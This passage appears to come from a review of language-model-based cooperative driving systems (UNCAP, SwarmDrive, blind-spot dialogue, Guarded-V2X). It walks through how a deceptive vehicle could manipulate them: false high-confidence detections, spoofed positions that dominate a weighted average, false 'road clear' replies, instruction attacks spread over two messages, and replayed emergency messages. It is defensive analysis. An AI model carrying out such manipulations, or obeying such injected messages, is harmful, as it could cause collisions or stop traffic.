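3. The selected senders describe the objects they detect, with a confidence for each.
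4. The receiver merges these with its own detections and gives the result to a vision-language model, which chooses an action such as merging or waiting.

A detector's raw confidence may not match its accuracy, so the sender calibrates it on labelled images. Suppose the detector gives an object a score of 0.80 for "car", 0.15 for "truck" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". The sender takes the second-highest score, 0.15, and calculates how often the correct class scored at least that much in the calibration images. If it did so 90 per cent of the time, the sender reports a confidence of 0.90. (The paper's final formula labels this quantity "uncertainty", but its derivation shows that it is confidence.) This confidence covers the object's class but not its position, so a sender can be 90 per cent confident that an object is a car and still put it in the wrong lane.

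If both vehicles detect an object, the receiver keeps the higher of the two confidences. It measures the benefit as the natural logarithm of the ratio of this merged confidence to its own. In the tests, average confidence rose from 0.25 to 0.71, a gain of ln(0.71 / 0.25), or 1.04.

Keeping the higher number avoids double counting, because two reports with a confidence of 0.7 still give 0.7. It also keeps objects that only the sender reports, which bring the largest gain. However, the receiver's failure to detect an object can never lower the merged confidence. An attacker who invents a pedestrian and states a confidence of 0.99 therefore adds that pedestrian to the scene at 0.99, even if the receiver has a clear view of an empty road. Calibration corrects overconfidence in an honest sender's detector, but it does not stop an attacker from stating any number.

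Bhatt, Li and colleagues (2026) write in a later article, *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*, that UNCAP discounts "potentially misleading observations". UNCAP's filter compares the model's confidence in its plan with and without a message, and leaves out the message if it doesn't raise that confidence. This could remove a warning the car needs. Suppose the receiving car is 80 per cent confident in its plan to merge, and a true report of a hidden, fast-moving car lowers that to 30 per cent. If the receiving car applies the filter to its existing plan, it discards the report.

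The published prompt for merging lists the confidence beside each vehicle, but its merging rules use only lanes, distances and speeds. They also forbid merging if the model has no descriptions of other cars. A false description of one distant car could therefore lead the model to merge when it would otherwise have waited.

The main results are averages over four scenarios from a dataset built with the CARLA simulator:

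| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48.9% | 39.7% | – |
| Messages from everyone, no merging of detections | 52.4% | 79.6% | 89 KB |
| Messages from everyone, merged | 78.8% | 87.2% | 89 KB |
| Full UNCAP | 80.3% | 89.2% | 33 KB |

The abstract's 31 per cent improvement is a gain of 31 percentage points over driving without messages. That baseline is doubtful, because a standard CARLA driving score cannot exceed the percentage of the route completed. The second row is a safer baseline. Merging detections added 26.4 points to it, and selecting senders added another 1.5 while cutting the data sent by 63 per cent. Bhatt and colleagues did not test merging without the confidence values, so it is unclear how much those values contributed to the gain.

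The tests also did not include a deceptive sender. Each decision took about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 21 metres.

### SwarmDrive: agreement between messages

In *SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small language model in each vehicle assigns probabilities to possible actions, such as 60 per cent for stopping and 40 per cent for going. The vehicle measures how widely the probabilities are spread as *entropy*, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. If the entropy is high enough, the vehicle asks its neighbours for help. It will not ask if its model gives a wrong action a very high probability, perhaps because the model doesn't account for the fact that a van could hide a pedestrian.

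The prompt for helping vehicles requests the most relevant evidence, a recommended manoeuvre and a confidence score. The receiver's prompt instructs its model to consider hidden areas, collision risk and whether the messages agree, and to put safety before efficiency if the evidence is uncertain or conflicting. This is sensible when honest vehicles disagree, but an attacker can claim high confidence and use several identities to create agreement.

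SwarmDrive also has a formula that averages the vehicles' action probabilities. It gives each vehicle a weight inversely proportional to its distance from the *conflict zone*, where the vehicles' paths could cross. The weights do not depend on confidence or trust, and each vehicle reports its own position. Suppose an attacker claims to be 2 metres from the zone, while the receiver and an honest helper are 10 and 20 metres away. The attacker's weight is:

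(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/10 + 1/20) = 77 per cent

If the attacker assigns all its probability to "go", the average is at least 77 per cent "go", even if both honest vehicles are certain that the receiver should stop. The instruction to put safety first might prevent this, but the paper doesn't explain how the prompt and the formula work together.

Qiu and colleagues tested the system at one simulated intersection with a blocked view, using a simplified model of driving and communication. A car driving alone completed 68.9 per cent of runs without a collision or other failure. With messages over an assumed 6G network, that share rose to 94.1 per cent, and a decision took 151.4 milliseconds. Under assumptions closer to conventional V2X radio, the share was 83.5 per cent and a decision took 218.9 milliseconds.

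Qiu and colleagues did not test deceptive senders, and they leave trust between vehicles to future work. They did test lost messages, and the success rate was still 76.9 per cent when 40 per cent of messages were lost. This is weak evidence of how the system would handle false messages, because a false message stays in the average, unlike a lost one.

### Asking about a blind spot

In *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that requests information only when needed. An object detector lists the objects in the front camera's view, and a vision-language model assesses whether any of them hides something that matters for the planned manoeuvre. If so, a geometric calculation finds the connected vehicle that best matches the object blocking the view. The receiver then requests that vehicle's observations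 in the relevant direction.

In one example, a car wants to turn left, but an oncoming car, also waiting to turn left, blocks its view of the traffic behind. It asks the oncoming car about the hidden area, learns that no vehicles are there, and turns. In another, a car about to pass a stopped vehicle asks whether anyone is in front of it and learns that a pedestrian is crossing.

Ma and colleagues recorded data with two real cars and replayed it offline, because the models were too slow for live driving. Detecting objects took less than 0.07 seconds, but reasoning about blind spots took about 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the model. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 69 metres in 5 seconds. For the two smaller models, generating the dialogue took another 20 to 35 seconds. The two most accurate models, GPT-4o and Claude-3, identified 80.0 and 83.3 per cent of the blind spots that human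 drivers considered critical, and would not have asked about the rest. When they asked, they obtained the relevant information 95.1 and 92.1 per cent of the time.

None of these tests included a deceptive vehicle. In the left-turn example, a false reply of "no vehicles" could cause a collision, and the receiver cannot check the reply because it asks only about places its own sensors cannot see. Adding a confidence score would not help, since a deceptive vehicle could report complete confidence.

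The published reply template has fields for an object, a rough distance and a state of motion, but none for reporting that the replying car cannot see the area. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) stresses the difference between having no information about an area and knowing that it is free. A receiving car that confuses the two may turn into traffic that neither it nor the replying car could see.

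When a message conflicts with what a vehicle's own sensors detect, the vehicle could also ask the sender to clarify it. An honest sender that examines a new image might correct a hallucination, although its model might repeat the mistake. Asking for a measured position and time would be most useful, because the receiver could then test a claim that had been vague. Asking a different vehicle what is at that location, without mentioning the claim, would give more independent evidence.

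Other systems use dialogue mainly to coordinate actions, and vehicles can agree on who goes first without establishing that the road is clear. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* describes CoLMDriver, in which vehicles propose manoeuvres and revise them after criticism from a model, and AgentsCoMerge, which uses dialogue to coordinate merging from a ramp.

### Guarded-V2X: restricting what text can trigger

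A receiver can also limit the damage a message could do without deciding whether the message is true. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) presents Guarded-V2X, which takes this approach for advisory services such as summarising messages and supporting traffic operators. Guarded-V2X does not control vehicles or prevent collisions directly.

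Rules and a small classifier first screen incoming text. A language model must then give its decision in a fixed data format, and the system checks that decision against a policy before acting. Other controls limit which software tools the model can use and how often. The final reviewers see only a few fields, such as the type of action and a risk score, so instructions in the original text cannot reach them directly.

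If an advisory orders the system to reveal stored certificates, for example, the system can refuse because the policy doesn't allow that action. But a false accident report may pass every check if the policy allows accident warnings. The tests covered attempts to manipulate the model with instructions, but not false claims about the road.

Dewangan and Msahli report that the delay for the safeguards was at most 118 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases. This excludes the roughly 4 seconds that the large language model in the robustness tests took to respond.

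In 500 attacks that spread an instruction over two messages, the guarded system produced no unsafe responses, while each unguarded model produced three. With only 500 trials, the guarded system's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, the rate reported for the unguarded models. Elsewhere, the paper claims a reduction of 34.1 percentage points on the same test, which is impossible from a starting rate of 0.6 per cent. In an earlier test with single-message attacks, a version without all the safeguards still accepted about 57 per cent of the attacks.

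The classifier wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of harmless inputs. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, it would flag about 27 harmless messages for each attack it caught.

### Allowing a message to add caution but never remove it

A similar restriction could apply to driving. The receiver would let an unconfirmed message make it more cautious, but never less. For speed, the rule is:

permitted speed = the lower of the speed its own sensors justify and the speed the message suggests

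If the vehicle's own sensors support a speed of 10 metres per second, an unconfirmed warning could reduce it to 7, but an unconfirmed report of a clear road could not raise it to 12. A fixed list of permitted actions could enforce this rule by including "slow down" and "wait" but not "proceed". Dewangan and Msahli did not test this use of their design.

Under this rule, a false report of a clear road cannot make the car take a risk it would otherwise avoid. The rule also makes some true messages useless. In the example from Ma and colleagues, the car waiting to turn left could not turn on the basis of the other car's answer, and would have to wait until its own sensors showed that the road was clear.

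Slowing down can also let the car check a hidden place with its own sensors in time to stop. In the earlier example, a van hides a pedestrian until the car is 6 metres away, which is too close to stop from 10 metres per second. With the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car can stop in time only if it has already slowed to about 7.4 metres per second. Driving the previous 30 metres at that speed instead of 10 metres per second adds about one second to the trip.

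Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, suggests milder responses when the receiver's V2X equipment is not reliable enough to start automatic braking. The car could warn the driver, build up brake pressure or tighten the seat belts. It could also lower its detection threshold where another vehicle should appear. In the company's example, this cuts the time needed to recognise a risk from 400 to 100 milliseconds. But an attacker could send a false warning to lower the threshold, making the detector more likely to report a vehicle that isn't there and so appear to confirm the warning.

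### False warnings that stop traffic

The asymmetric rule doesn't prevent an attacker from stopping cars, because stopping counts as caution. *Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2022) simulates an attacker who records messages from an approaching emergency vehicle and replays them. Three cars ahead stop to make way and arrive late, while the attacker drives past them and reaches the destination right after the real emergency vehicle.

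*Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) warns that a vehicle reacting to a false incident may also endanger others. The rule must therefore limit how suddenly the car slows in response to an unconfirmed message.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how cautious behaviour can cause delays that accumulate, although it involved no attack and no messages between cars. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused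 traffic jams. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A car that receives V2X warnings would also need a way to start moving again. One option is for the car to slow down for an unconfirmed warning but stop only if its own sensors find a reason to. An attacker who invented ten pedestrians behind parked vans would then delay a passing car by about ten seconds, using the estimate above, instead of stopping it ten times.

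Some warnings do require a stop, such as the truck's warning about the Audi. The receiving car could wait a few seconds, long enough for the Audi to cross, and then edge forward until it can see. The truck's instruction to stay until it sends an all-clear would then no longer hold the car indefinitely. An attacker could keep renewing the warning, so the car would also have to limit the total time it waits because of unconfirmed messages. If it applied that limit to each sender, an attacker could get around it with forged identities. A limit for each place would avoid this, but after a run of false warnings, the car might ignore a true one about the same place.
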